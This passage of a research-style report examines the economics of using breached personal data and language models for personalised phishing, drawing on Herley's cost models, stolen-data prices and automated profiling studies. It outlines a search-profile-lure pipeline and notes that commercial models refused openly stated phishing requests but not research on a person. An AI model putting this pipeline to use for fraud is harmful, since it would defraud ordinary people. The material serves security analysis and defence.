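# Breached Personal Data and Language Models in Targeted Phishing and Fraud

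## Bulk and targeted phishing, and what each costs the attacker

Phishing is fraud in which a criminal poses as a bank, an employer, a delivery firm or some other party the target trusts, and asks for money, a password or personal details. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary as an attempt to get sensitive data through a fraudulent request, in an email or on a website, from someone posing as a legitimate business or reputable person. Criminals now also do this by text message and phone.

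In *bulk phishing*, a criminal sends the same deceptive message to many people. In *spear phishing*, the criminal writes a message for one person, using facts about that person. Bulk phishing costs almost nothing per recipient but fools very few of them. Spear phishing fools far more, but somebody has to find the facts and write the message, so criminals have mostly used it on people worth the effort, such as executives and politicians. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the security firm Barracuda Networks, which linked spear phishing to 66% of data breaches although it makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails. These figures deserve some caution because Barracuda sells protection against such emails, and because a break-in at a company differs from fraud against a private person.

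That division of labour is now in doubt. Criminals can get large amounts of *breached data*, meaning personal records taken from an organisation or device without permission and then sold, shared or leaked. Language models, which are programs that write fluent text on request, can use those records to write a different message to each person. In principle, a criminal with both could send everyone in a stolen database a personalised message as easily as spammers send everyone the same one. Whether this works in practice depends on what each step costs and how much money the average target brings in.

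### One record, from leak to cash

In the *data* step of this fictional example, an intruder copies an energy supplier's customer database. The row for one customer, Ellen Marsh, contains her name, email address, mobile number, home address, date of birth, tariff, and the date and amount of her last payment.

Other sources could supply similar facts. An *infostealer log* holds the passwords, cookies and autofill details that malware copies from one infected computer. A *data broker* is a company that lawfully collects and sells personal data about people who are not its customers. Europol, the EU's police agency, devoted part of its 2025 assessment of organised crime online, "Steal, deal, and repeat", to the places where criminals trade data and access, according to the criminal-law journal eucrim (2025). The price of Ellen's row varies a good deal with its contents.

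To make a database row useful, someone or some program has to pick out what matters and summarise it in a *profile* of the target, from which the criminal writes the message. Ellen's might note that her fixed tariff ends next month. Czybik and colleagues automated this step in an experiment at a university. Their software searched the web for each person's email address, then one language model extracted details about that person from the pages it found, another wrote the profile, and a third drafted the email. All three were *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, so no AI company could see or refuse the requests. A criminal who already has Ellen's row can skip the web search.

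The *lure* is the message or call that tries to get the target to act. Ellen's appears to come from her supplier and concerns the tariff she really has. A bulk phisher would send the same notice to a million people, most of whom have never been customers of that supplier. The next step is *delivery*. Spam filters block domains that send too much, so the sender has to keep buying new ones. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* that delivery costs about one cent per email.

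Following the link is the *click*, and the share of recipients who click is the *click rate*. If Ellen clicks, she has not lost anything yet, because the page behind the link still has to persuade her to enter her card details or approve a transfer. This is the *payment* step. The share of clicks that end in money for the attacker is the *conversion rate*, and the sum the attacker gets from a successful case is the *payoff*.

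The last step is *cash-out*, turning the stolen funds into money that the bank can't take back. Most bank transactions are reversible, as Herley explains in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014), and banks reverse them once they discover the fraud. Thieves therefore recruit *money mules*, people who accept the transfer into their own accounts, often without understanding what it is, and forward the money by an irreversible route.

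| Step | What bulk phishing takes | What spear phishing by hand takes |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A list of addresses | Records, or research on each person |
| Profile | Nothing | Human time for every target |
| Lure | One text for everyone | Human time for every target |
| Delivery | A very small sum per message | A very small sum per message |
| Click | Nothing | Nothing |
| Payment | One fake page for everyone, sometimes a conversation with each person who responds | The same |
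| Cash-out | Mules, for every victim | Mules, for every victim |

A language model most directly affects the profile and the lure. The last two rows look the same in both columns, and making messages easier to write does not by itself change them.

### Why criminals left most people alone

Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley set out the economics behind that table in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), before language models could write a plausible email. He asked why only a small fraction of the nearly two billion people using the internet came to harm in any year, even though many neglected the most basic precautions. He traced this to a difference in how attackers' costs grow. Doubling the number of targets much less than doubles the cost of a *scalable* attack, but it doubles the cost of a *non-scalable* attack, because each target takes effort. The reward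 in both cases is N × Y × V, where N is the number of people attacked, Y the share who succumb (the yield) and V the average sum taken from each victim. When rewards grow in step with N and costs do not, "you attack everyone as often as possible", Herley said when presenting the paper, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

His worked example starts from a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. Suppose it only broke even, so that $2,800 was also its cost. Someone who spends an hour on each target, at the US minimum wage, can reach 386 people for the same money. That is a disadvantage in reach of roughly 900,000 to one. To earn as much as the spammer for equal spending, the targeted attacker has to make it up through a higher yield, richer victims, or both:

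(Yₙ / Yₛ) × (Vₙ / Vₛ) ≥ Nₛ / Nₙ

where n marks the non-scalable attack and s the scalable one. Yield cannot carry this alone. Herley cites an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues in which generic phishing emails succeeded with 16% of recipients and targeted ones with 72%. That is a 4.5-fold improvement, and it does little for someone whose reach is smaller by a factor of 100,000.

The 350 million emails in the bulk campaign earned $0.000008 each. If personal details multiplied that by 4.5, the gain would be less than three thousandths of a cent per message, and personalising would have to cost less than that to be profitable. No human effort was cheap enough in 2010, which is why Herley concluded that a scalable attack has to be automated from end to end.

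A targeted attacker needs victims with more to lose than the average person, and Herley argued that this requires wealth to be both concentrated and visible. If everybody had the same savings, choosing victims carefully would gain nothing. If savings differed but nobody outside the bank could tell whose were large, the attacker would be choosing at random and would get the average. An hour per person starts to make sense only when a few people hold much of the money and an outsider can see who they are. By Herley's figure, fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth. The exact share is sensitive to how one models the very top of the distribution, but his argument holds as long as it is small. The other 98% are safe from this kind of attacker because they aren't worth an hour of work.

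Breached data could weaken this protection in two ways. A stolen customer list from a private bank identifies wealthy people, which helps a criminal who still works by hand pick the right few hundred targets. A stolen list from Ellen's energy supplier reveals little about her savings, but it spares the criminal from having to research each person on it. Only the second effect brings spear phishing closer to bulk phishing.

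### Dogs' names and rare victims

Facts about ordinary people used to be expensive to collect relative to what an attacker could gain from them. Banks and websites have long relied on *knowledge-based verification*, which checks identity by asking for facts such as a date of birth or a pet's name, so knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally get an attacker into their bank account. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) use this example to show that a trick that works against a chosen target can lose money across a population, because finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the names are worth. They argue that a large-scale attack has to be profitable "in expectation", averaged over everyone the attacker tries, including people who have no dog or whose bank asks a different question.

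The example assumes that an attacker has to look up each dog's name. If a company stores the answers to its security questions and the file leaks, an attacker can get a million dogs' names at once, each for a millionth of the price of the file. The argument about cost is therefore weaker for any fact in a breached database. The argument about value still holds, because most of the names don't give access to anything.

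Herley developed that second half in later work. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) he called a target *viable* if attacking that person yields a net profit, and treated the attacker's choice of whom to attack as a classification problem with errors of both kinds. Let d be the share of viable people in the population, G the net gain from a viable one, and C the cost of an attack that yields nothing. Attacking everyone pays only if

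d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable, the gain has to be at least 99 times the cost. A rich person is not necessarily a viable target. The names of the world's richest people are public, he points out, but a thief who gets someone's banking password has still failed if the money cannot be moved irreversibly, however large the balance.

When attacking everyone is unprofitable, the attacker has to guess who is viable from outward signs, which gets harder as viable people get rarer. Herley considers an attacker who can tell viable people from non-viable ones 90% of the time and whose gain is nine times the cost of a failed attempt. If one person in ten is viable, about 8.2% of the population become victims under the most profitable strategy. If one in a hundred is viable, 0.34% do. A tenfold drop in viable people thus reduces the number of victims by a factor of 24. *Security, Cybercrime,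 and Scale* has a similar calculation. If one person in 10,000 is viable and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, he has to find an observable trait that is 500 times as common among viable people as among the rest. To identify such a trait he also needs examples of past victims, which he lacks when victims are rare.

These results are very sensitive to C, the cost of an attempt. Suppose the gain from a viable target is $100. If an attempt costs an hour at the minimum wage, $7.25, attacking everyone is profitable only when more than about one person in 14 is viable. If an attempt costs three cents, one in 3,300 is enough, so the attacker has little need to sort the list first.

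Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. Attackers can target many people or put a lot of work into a few, but can almost never do both, which is why the average person has had little to fear from a well-resourced attacker. The researchers expect language models to end that trade-off. They argue that the models' mistakes matter little to a criminal, because if 10% of attempts fail when the model invents a weakness, the attack loses only 10% of its value. This is right as long as a failed attempt takes the attacker almost no money or work. Herley's argument concerns cases where failed attempts take more, so for fraud the disagreement depends on how much human work is needed after the victim clicks.

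### The profit formula

The whole chain reduces to one line:

**expected profit per target = click rate × conversion rate × payoff − cost of data, message, delivery and labour**

Heiding and colleagues use nearly the same model. They multiply the payoff by the probability of a click and the probability that a click turns into revenue, then subtract the value of the time spent and a fixed cost per message. (Their printed cost equation has a minus sign before the fixed cost, which would make it a saving, but their reported results come out only if it is added.) Their version has no term for data because their software gathered its facts from public web pages. They leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they say probably makes their profit estimates too high.

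Labour is hard to fit into the formula, which counts cost per target, because much of the labour is spent only on people who respond. Suppose a criminal spends half an hour on each person who clicks. At a click rate of 10%, that averages three minutes per target. If a better lure raises the click rate to 30%, the average rises to nine minutes. A more persuasive message therefore raises costs as well as revenue, and whether it increases the attacker's profit depends on who the additional clickers are.

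Herley argued in 2012 that advance-fee scammers openly mention Nigeria to avoid wasting time. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but once somebody replies, the scammer has to spend hours on correspondence and sometimes phone calls. A far-fetched story that mentions Nigeria puts off everyone except the most gullible, which saves the scammer from spending those hours on people who will see through it later. A well-researched personal lure would also draw in sceptical people who back out at the payment stage, so the conversion rate may well be lower for personalised lures than for crude ones. Heiding and colleagues apply the same range of conversion rates to both.

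Two further quantities follow from the formula. *Uplift* is how much higher the click rate of personalised lures is than that of generic lures sent to comparable people. The *break-even record price* is the most an attacker could pay for one person's data before personalising stops paying. With uplift in percentage points, and the conversion rate and payoff the same for both kinds of lure,

break-even record price = uplift × conversion rate × payoff − extra cost of message, delivery and labour

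If Ellen's row sells for less than this, a criminal does better by using it than by sending her the generic message.

### Three tests for "like bulk phishing"

People often say that language models have made spear phishing as cheap as spam. The statement combines several separate claims, which are easier to check with three tests.

Studies fairly consistently find that writing to one more target costs almost nothing. Hazell's *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) put a personalised email at less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports $0.002 to $0.004 for generating the text alone. Czybik and colleagues put the search, profile and email together at just under three cents per person, or about $120 for 4,010 people. Each email took 45 seconds of computing on a single graphics processor, while writing 100 such emails by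 hand took them nearly 12 hours, or about seven minutes each.

Herley's $2,800 buys 386 targets at an hour each, about 3,200 at seven minutes each, and about 93,000 at three cents each. The spammer reached 350 million. The disadvantage in reach has fallen from 900,000:1 to a little under 4,000:1, but personalised email is still thousands of times more expensive per target than that spam campaign.

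Whether three cents counts as "near zero" therefore depends on the comparison. A criminal with a fixed budget and unlimited addresses should care about return per dollar, and by that measure spam as cheap as Herley's example is very hard to beat. But a breached database is a finite list. Once its owner has sent everyone on it the generic message, sending them more spam brings in little, and the relevant comparison is between what a better message would earn from each person and what it would cost. This comparison fits breached data better, and by this standard a cost is near zero when it is low enough that going after the whole list is profitable without first picking out the best targets.

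Heiding and colleagues estimate that model-written spear phishing has a one-off software cost of $16,120, plus about five cents per message for computing and domains. The per-message cost grows in proportion to the number of messages, which alone would make the attack non-scalable by Herley's definition. The one-off cost makes the total behave more like that of a scalable attack. Leaving labour aside, going from 10,000 targets to 20,000 raises the total by 3%, while going from one million to two million raises it by about three quarters. The attack therefore looks scalable for tens of thousands of targets and much less so for millions, at least until computing gets cheaper.

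**The average-person test is whether personalising is more profitable than sending a generic lure, even when the victim has only average wealth.** Herley's targeted attacker had to find the rich few. If the formula gives a higher profit for a personalised lure with an ordinary person's payoff in it, attackers no longer need to do that, and most people lose the protection of not being worth targeting. A low writing cost is not enough to pass the test, because the result also depends on the uplift, the price of the record, and the conversion rate, which researchers know least about. An attack could pass the marginal-cost test and fail this one if personal details bring in few extra victims or if a usable record costs more than those victims are worth. The payoff used must also be that of an average victim. An average over reported losses will be too high if large losses are more likely to be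 reported to the police.

The human-time test is whether any step after the lure needs human time per victim. Herley's 2014 article classes the Nigerian scam as scalable in its opening email and non-scalable afterwards, and a model-written lure with a human fraudster behind it would have the same structure. Cheap lures would then produce more replies than the fraudsters could handle, so the number of staff would limit the crime. Software's ability to write the first message does not show that it can also take over the conversation.

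Cashing out is the harder constraint. According to Herley, a money mule can handle only one or two transfers before transactions start to bounce, so the business is limited by recruiting mules, not by stealing passwords. He thinks this explains reports that stolen bank credentials sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. If the same holds for the fraud against Ellen, a criminal who can write to everyone in her supplier's database for a few cents each can still rob only as many of them as he has mules to receive the money.

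## Finding out what stolen personal data costs and whom it covers

Published figures for the cost of data in the profit formula range from about a tenth of a cent to about $300 per person. A criminal can ignore the price of Ellen's row if it is a tenth of a cent, but at $3 the row costs a hundred times as much as the email a model writes from it. Much of the variation in published figures comes from how sellers package records.

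### Where criminals buy and share records

Researchers writing in The Conversation describe a supply chain much like that for legal goods. Hackers steal the data, wholesalers advertise it, and fraudsters buy and use it. From September 2020 to April 2021 the researchers tracked 30 *darknet markets*, which look like ordinary shopping sites but open only with special software or authorisation codes. They counted 2,158 sellers and 632,207 sales worth about $140 million. The average sale was about $222, but a sale could be anything from one bank login to a file on thousands of people.

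In the early 2010s, most of the selling that academics studied took place on forums, according to *SoK*, a 2025 Cambridge review by Marjanov and Hutchings of 31 studies of stolen-data markets. Paste sites, where anyone can publish plain text, and dedicated shops came later, and the most recent studies describe a move to messaging apps, especially Telegram. Forums gave buyers some protection through ratings, moderators and *escrow*, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive. The move to messaging apps may bring back the distrust that these protections reduced. One estimate in the review is that 30% of sellers on lower-tier markets cheat buyers by delivering bad data or nothing. A buyer who couldn't tell which sellers were honest would pay about $1.43 for every dollar's worth of real data, a difference far too small to explain why published prices vary so much.

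*Stayin' Alive*, by Marjanov, Tsuchiya and colleagues at Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon, is the largest study of the Telegram trade. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the team searched for new channels about every ten days, using keywords in 12 languages, references on criminal forums, and links inside channels they had already found. They checked candidates by hand and collected 1,521 channels, 14 million messages and 3.6 million shared files. Ordinary surveys of Telegram miss almost all of these channels. Of the 715 old enough for a comparison, only six appeared in a combined list of more than 208,000 general channels.

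The team used a language model on their own machines to label what was offered in a weekly sample of messages from each channel. Stolen logins made up 22% of the labels, infostealer logs 21%, payment cards 19%, breached databases 18%, personal information 14% and scans of identity documents 4%. These shares are approximate, since agreement among the model and two human coders was 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.89 between the two humans. They reflect how often each type came up in a channel, not how many records changed hands. Someone seeking facts for a lure would mainly use the databases and personal information, which together make up about a third of the labels.

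The login and log channels are run most like businesses. Many operators call their channels "clouds", post new stock daily or hourly, and sell subscriptions for roughly $40 to $70 a week or $120 to $250 a month, often using software to take payment. With a subscription, the price per person depends on how many people's records the buyer manages to use. Someone who pays $250 and uses 10,000 people's records in a month pays 2.5 cents per person.

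People trade databases and personal information in a looser, more opportunistic part of Telegram, with more discussion and less automation. Besides countries and nationalities, sellers' file names include words for age, sex, work and money, such as "old", "rich", "investors" and "gambling". Herley's targeted attacker needed some outward sign of who was worth attacking, and these labels offer one. The researchers did not open the files, for ethical reasons, so they could not verify the data or the labels.

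About 155 of the channels are *gateway channels*, which mainly hold links to the current addresses of data channels so that members can regroup after a ban. The linked channels last longer than unlinked ones and grow more than twice as fast. They deal almost entirely in logins and logs, and hardly ever in databases. The average data channel stays active for 35 weeks and has about 2,600 members. Bans became more likely after Telegram announced in September 2024 that it would cooperate more with the police.

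English made up around 70% of weekly messages in mid-2021 and about 50% later, followed by Chinese and Spanish. This decline matters for price research because 29 of the 31 studies in Marjanov and Hutchings' review covered English-language markets, while 12 covered Russian ones and three covered German ones. Far less published evidence exists on what local data costs in Brazil or Indonesia. The United States appears most often in the file names for both databases and personal information, followed by China, and then by countries including India, France, Russia and Germany.

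Criminals can also buy or look up data on one person at a time. Bergeron (2026), in *Automated Telegram Bot Uses One Leak to Compile a Full Dossier*, describes a bot that she found while monitoring criminal channels for the security firm Flare. The user enters an email address, and within seconds the bot returns old passwords, usernames, phone numbers and names merged from many breaches. Combining breaches used to require access to several files, the skill to standardize their formats, and time to resolve contradictions between them. Bergeron gives no price for a lookup and did not measure how often the profiles are right. Still, the service makes a sparse record more useful, because an email address alone is enough to retrieve data that other companies have lost about the same person.

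The last channel is free distribution. Some sellers post a sample to prove that their data is real, and some files leak after the first sale. In *Data Breaches, Phishing, or Malware?*, a 2017 Google study, Thomas, Li and colleagues assumed that logins criminals sell privately eventually surface for free. The approach largely worked, and they gathered 1.9 billion usernames and passwords without buying or trading any, most of them from 258 files on members-only forums. Many of the breaches dated from 2012 to 2014, so the free data was often several years old.

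### Published prices

Two security companies published price lists in 2026. SOCRadar's *Dark Web Price Index 2026* lists a personal record, meaning an email address, phone number or home address, at $1 to $4 and a US Social Security number at $1 to $6. A scan of an identity document costs $30 to $60, an infostealer log $5 to $50, and a complete medical record $250 to $310.

*What is the Cost of Your Data on the Dark Web?* (Bergeron and Bergeron, 2026), a study from Flare, estimates the prices of 25 kinds of personal data from 348 listings of breached data dated 2008 to 2026. Sellers usually ask one price for a bundle, so the researchers adjusted each price for inflation and the number of people in the file, then used a model to divide it among the kinds of data according to which ones appeared together. They estimated $0.83 for an email address, $0.97 for a phone number, $4 for a Social Security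 number and about $300 for a health record.

On these figures, Ellen's email address and mobile number cost $1.80 together, not counting the facts about her tariff. If records really cost $1 to $4 each, data would cost 30 to 130 times the three cents per person that Czybik and colleagues spent, and a criminal would have to choose carefully whose record to buy.

Prices in academic studies vary widely. In the studies that Marjanov and Hutchings collected, sellers on forums between 2004 and 2007 asked $400 to $1,500 for a database of millions of email addresses, or at most 0.15 cents per address. In 2017 the mean price of *fullz*, packages with enough detail to impersonate somebody, was $24 per identity, 6,000 times the cheapest offer of $1 for 250 identities (0.4 cents each).

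The most likely reason for most of that gap is the number of records sold at once. SOCRadar states that sellers deal in personal records in bulk, but the bulk price seems unlikely to be $1 each, because a list of a million customers would then cost $1 million. Bergeron and Bergeron gave extra weight to listings that covered one person and one kind of data, reasoning that these give the cleanest signal. Such listings probably also have the highest price per person, which would bias the model towards retail prices.

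According to SOCRadar, an infostealer log less than 48 hours old can sell for several times the price of an older one because its passwords and cookies still work. The Cambridge review finds signs that prices have fallen slightly over time, probably because supply is large, so an average from Flare's 18-year sample may overstate current prices. The effect of the victim's country is also unclear. Older research found higher prices for data from the US and Europe, but SOCRadar lists US payment cards as the cheapest because there are so many of them.

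The companies' methods also deserve some suspicion. Flare's model assigns a car's licence plate, which anyone can read in the street, a value of $62, about fifteen times that of a Social Security number. Bergeron and Bergeron explain that plates tend to appear in expensive bundles with insurance and location records, and the model attributes part of the bundle's price to them. That is a fair explanation, but bundling could also inflate the estimated value of any data usually sold with more valuable records, including health records. SOCRadar's 2026 index draws largely on its annual reports for 2024 and 2025 and does not give the number of listings behind each price. Both firms sell monitoring of criminal markets, so they benefit when stolen data looks valuable.

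Finally, nearly all of these figures are asking prices. Unsold data can stay listed for months while good offers disappear, which probably biases samples upwards.

### A database for $3.5 million

The unit price of stolen data depends heavily on what is counted. In a well-known wholesale offer from April 2024, a seller using the name USDoD asked $3.5 million for the database of National Public Data, a US data broker that supplied records to investigators and background-check websites. The seller advertised 2.9 billion rows, or about 0.12 cents a row.

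The data covers fewer people than it has rows, though. *Inside the 3 Billion People National Public Data Breach*, by Hunt, who runs the breach-checking site Have I Been Pwned, examines two files that had reached him by early June. The same person often had several rows, with the names in a different order or another address in the same city. In a sample of 100 million rows, only 31% had a unique Social Security number. At that rate, 2.9 billion rows would cover about 899 million people, at 0.39 cents each.

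Even 899 million looks too high, because the seller described the data as covering the entire population of the US, Canada and the UK, which Hunt puts at about 450 million people. Some of the excess may be dead people, since the files include some who died nearly two decades earlier. A sample of this kind would also miss duplicates that are far apart in the file. If the true number is 450 million, the price rises to 0.78 cents each.

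| Offer | Asking price | Price per person |
|---|---|---|
| One email address, phone number or home address (SOCRadar) | $1 to $4 | $1 to $4 |
| One email address, split out of bundles by a model (Bergeron and Bergeron) | $0.83 | $0.83 |
| One Social Security number (SOCRadar) | $1 to $6 | $1 to $6 |
| Cheapest fullz in 2017 (Marjanov and Hutchings) | $1 for 250 | 0.4 cents |
| Millions of email addresses, 2004 to 2007 (Marjanov and Hutchings) | $400 to $1,500 | At most 0.15 cents |
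| National Public Data, 2024 (Hunt) | $3.5 million | 0.4 to 0.8 cents |

A Social Security number that came with a name and address in the National Public Data offer was therefore 130 to 1,500 times cheaper than one from SOCRadar's list. The two prices attract different buyers. A criminal with a particular victim in mind will pay a few dollars for that person's record, because the alternative is an hour of research. A criminal who wants to write to everyone needs the wholesale price, which at less than a cent per record is below the three cents that each message costs. Section 7 calculates the break-even record price using both figures.

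It is doubtful that anyone paid the $3.5 million. TechRadar's *Were three billion people's details leaked online last week?* reported no evidence that anyone had. On 6 August 2024, four months after the offer, another person posted the Social Security files for free. A criminal who paid in April would have had a head start of a few months.

This example is a poor guide to the price of a smaller file, such as the customer list of Ellen's energy supplier. Few criminals can raise $3.5 million, which limits what the seller of a giant database can charge per row. Many more buyers can afford a fresh list of a million customers, so it could plausibly cost several cents per person, which is comparable to the cost of the message.

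### What a usable record contains

The price per row of stolen data means little unless the row can be used for phishing. The National Public Data files, for example, contained names, addresses and Social Security numbers but no email addresses, so a phisher would first have to match each person to an email address from another source. The files also left out people who had used services that remove personal data from brokers' lists, according to vx-underground, a group that examined them.

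A larger collection that circulated under the same company's name did contain 134 million email addresses, but its quality was poor. Hunt found his own email address on 28 rows, but none of the other details were his, including the two birth dates, which were in 1936 and 1967. A model using those rows would have written him a fluent message containing incorrect personal details. Some of the collection had already appeared in a separate breach. Hunt guessed that either the broker had collected publicly circulating data to enrich its product or someone was exploiting the publicity.

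Customer files from a single company tend to be better suited to phishing. Proton, which sells encrypted email, keeps a public list of breaches it finds where criminals trade data. It has listed 512 since the start of 2025, with more than 902 million records in total. Names and email addresses appear in nearly nine out of ten breaches, and a phone number or postal address in three quarters. Passwords appear in 47%, and 42% contain both a name and a home address. Financial information appears in only about 5%. Each breach counts equally in these percentages, whether it covers a thousand people or ten million.

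A phisher can start with only names and email addresses, because the source of the file also reveals something about each person in it. Everyone on the energy supplier's list is its customer, so a phisher who knows where the list came from can pose as the supplier without any other data. The date Ellen's tariff ends makes the message more convincing, but many files may not include it. Section 4 covers how much such details add to the click rate.

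Some stolen facts also go out of date faster than others. A date of birth never changes and people often keep an email address for decades, but a tariff, a recent order or a hotel booking stops being useful within weeks. A criminal with an old free dump can still address Ellen by name and quote her date of birth, but he gives himself away if he refers to a supplier she left two years ago.

Researchers have measured how stolen passwords age better than they have for other stolen data. Thomas and colleagues checked 751 million Google users whose details appeared in other companies' breaches and found that the leaked password still opened the Google account in 6.9% of cases, or 51.8 million. The match rate was 11.9% for passwords that malware had captured and 24.8% for those that victims had typed into phishing pages. A password from another company's breach opens a Google account only if the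 owner reused it there, whereas some phishing pages imitated the Gmail login. The researchers could not tell which service each phished password was meant for.

The 6.9% probably understates the risk at the time, since many of the breaches were years old and Google had already reset some passwords. The study is now nearly ten years old and login checks have changed, so it is mainly useful for showing how stolen passwords go out of date and how often people reuse them. Only 3.8% of people in those leaks had a postal address or an IP address (which gives a rough location) in the file. Thomas and colleagues collected only files with passwords, many of them stripped down to login details, and such files give a model very little to personalise with.

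Buyers behave as if fresh data is worth more. In several experiments, researchers deliberately leaked fake accounts to see when criminals would try them, and Marjanov and Hutchings conclude from these that most attempts come within a month. In one case involving Facebook accounts, half of all accesses came within 25 days. Another study, using Google's own data, recorded half of the access attempts within seven hours of the attack. These figures concern account takeover, which a victim can stop by changing a password. Personal details should stay useful for phishing much longer, because people can't change facts such as their date of birth.

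### Breaches in 2026

There were 1,969 reported data breaches in the United States in the first half of 2026, about 10% fewer than in the first half of 2025, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026). The nonprofit, which collects the notices companies must file with the authorities, counted 5,429 notices for those breaches.

One incident accounts for 275 million of the 343 million people counted as affected. Without it, the total would have fallen from 143 million to about 68 million. In April, attackers broke into Canvas, software that thousands of schools use to run their courses. The 275 million is the attackers' own figure, which a notice in Wisconsin repeated, and the notices that state a count confirm about 18,400 people. All these totals count exposures, so someone whose data three companies lost appears three times. They also leave out many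 breaches, because 36 states require companies to report breaches to a state agency but only 21 publish the reports.

Reports of personal data leaks through unauthorised access have risen sharply in Japan. Companies filed 166 in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to preliminary figures in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, a note published in October by the Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator. The daily rate rose from about ten in September to more than fifty in October. The total since April was 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, who add that many of the attacks probably involved AI tools.

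The regulator's running total of people affected since April is about 260 million, more than twice Japan's population. Many people must therefore be counted more than once, and the total does not show that everyone in Japan is in a leaked file. Four of the October incidents each affected more than 10 million people, while 588 affected 100,000 or fewer. For another 197, the number was not yet known. The count includes suspected leaks but excludes banks and telecoms companies, which report through other ministries.

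Some of the October rise may come from several companies reporting the same attack, because a contractor and its client can both file a report, according to the regulator's notes. Attacks on shared suppliers make these duplicate reports more common. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) describes a survey by MM Research Institute that counted 237 breaches in November. Providers of cloud services such as email distribution and customer analysis accounted for 52 of them, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. An attack on a service called KARTE on 13 November exposed data from about 2,200 companies. A breach like that can give a thief customer details from many businesses at once.

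What a count includes affects the total even more. Japan received 19,417 breach reports in fiscal 2025, according to another Jiji Press story, *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025*. That figure is much higher than the 2,094 because it covers every kind of breach and includes government agencies. An analyst who compared the two figures directly would wrongly conclude that breaches had collapsed.

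### What thieves take and what they sell

Marjanov and Hutchings found a mismatch between the kinds of data that organisations lose and the kinds that researchers see on sale, so more breaches do not necessarily mean more records on the market. The mismatch is clearest for medical records. Hospitals and insurers often report breaches, but they found little academic evidence of a widespread trade in medical data. Most claims about its value come from news reports and private companies, including SOCRadar's figure of $250 to $310 and Flare's figure of $300. The agreement between these two figures is weak evidence that many buyers pay such sums.

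Breach counts from 2026 also suggest that much of the most sensitive stolen data does not reach the places where outsiders can see it. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse reports that, where US notices identify what was exposed, 43% of breaches involved financial account information and 42% health information. In Proton's collection from criminal sites, financial information appears in about 5% of breaches. Part of the difference arises because US states mostly require notices for sensitive data such as account numbers, so a shop that loses only email addresses may never have to file one. Proton's list also covers other countries. Still, the gap seems too wide for these differences to explain fully.

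Owners sometimes pay a ransom to get stolen data back. Instructure, the company behind Canvas, paid attackers in May to return and destroy the data they had taken. According to the company, this included course names, enrolment details, private messages and email addresses, but no passwords or financial data. Such data would be worth far more to someone writing personalised lures than to a card thief. Outsiders cannot check whether the attackers kept a copy.

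Other thieves use the data themselves and never offer it to anyone, so studies of markets miss those records. The number of people in breach notices therefore overstates how many records a phisher can buy.

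## Judging how well models turn records into profiles

A criminal who has bought a file of stolen records has to turn each row into a profile he can use to write an email. Doing this by hand is the expensive part of spear phishing. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves on four targets to see how long an experienced phisher would need. Research took an average of 23.5 minutes per person, and writing the email took about ten. At the minimum wage Herley used, the research alone would cost $2.83 per target.

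### From search results to a summary

Software that replaces this research has to find material about the right person, discard what concerns other people, condense the rest, and choose a theme the person would find plausible. Czybik and colleagues kept the first five search results for each email address, a total of 20,050 web pages for 4,010 people. A small model had to strip out the menus, legal notices and other employees' details that fill staff pages. The software marked pages containing the exact address as reliable, and a larger model gave them more weight when writing the profile, which helped to separate people who share a name.

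The researchers prepared a set of fictitious senders in categories such as academic collaboration and training, and a model chose the theme by matching each person to one of them. Someone attacking a hospital or a bank would need a different set.

Reading the pages and writing the profiles took just under 30 of the 50 hours of computing, or about 27 seconds and one and a half cents per person. Search fees bring the cost of a profile to about two cents, which is two thirds of the cost of the finished email. A person's time at the minimum wage would cost 30 times as much for the five minutes that Czybik's team allowed for research, and 140 times as much for the 23 minutes that Heiding's team needed.

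AI companies have trouble blocking this step. The commercial models in Heiding's experiment never refused to research a person, although most refused when openly asked to write a phishing email. The researchers suspect that safeguards work less well when a model acts as an agent, using a search engine and a browser. People also look each other up every day for good reasons.

### How often the profile is right

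Heiding and colleagues graded their tool's profiles on a three-point scale. They judged that 88% were correct and detailed enough to use, 8% were about the right person but lacked detail, and 4% described somebody else.

These figures come from a small sample. The study sent 51 model-written emails, and if the grades cover all of them, 4% is two people. The true share of wrong identifications could then be anywhere from about 1% to 13%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

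The tool also had help from the participants, who had signed up for the study and stated their university and field of work. The software used both details to find them. A phisher who has only a common name and an email address would probably pick the wrong person more often. The researchers graded the profiles themselves, based on what they would have wanted to change, and the person described in a profile might notice mistakes they missed.

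The paper provides no evidence of how fast models are improving at building profiles, because it has no 2023 figure for profiles. Its discussion compares the 88% with 25% in 2023, but the 25% is the share of emails in the earlier study whose *text* needed no changes.

Czybik's team described their profiles as generally coherent and plausible, with some vague phrasing and some blending of people with similar names, but did not grade their accuracy. After reading the emails, they concluded that the quality of the profiles was the main factor that limited the attack. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the open-weight models in the main experiment. A researcher who wrote emails by hand from the same public information got more than twice the models' click rate, so the pages contained more useful material than the models used. Both studies used models from 2024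 and early 2025, and current ones should do better.

If 12 profiles in 100 are useless, the cost of each good one rises from 3 cents to 3.4 cents, which matters little to a criminal who writes to everyone on a list. A wrong profile matters much more to a human fraudster who uses it to decide whom to spend an afternoon on, because it may waste that afternoon.

### People with the longest profiles clicked least

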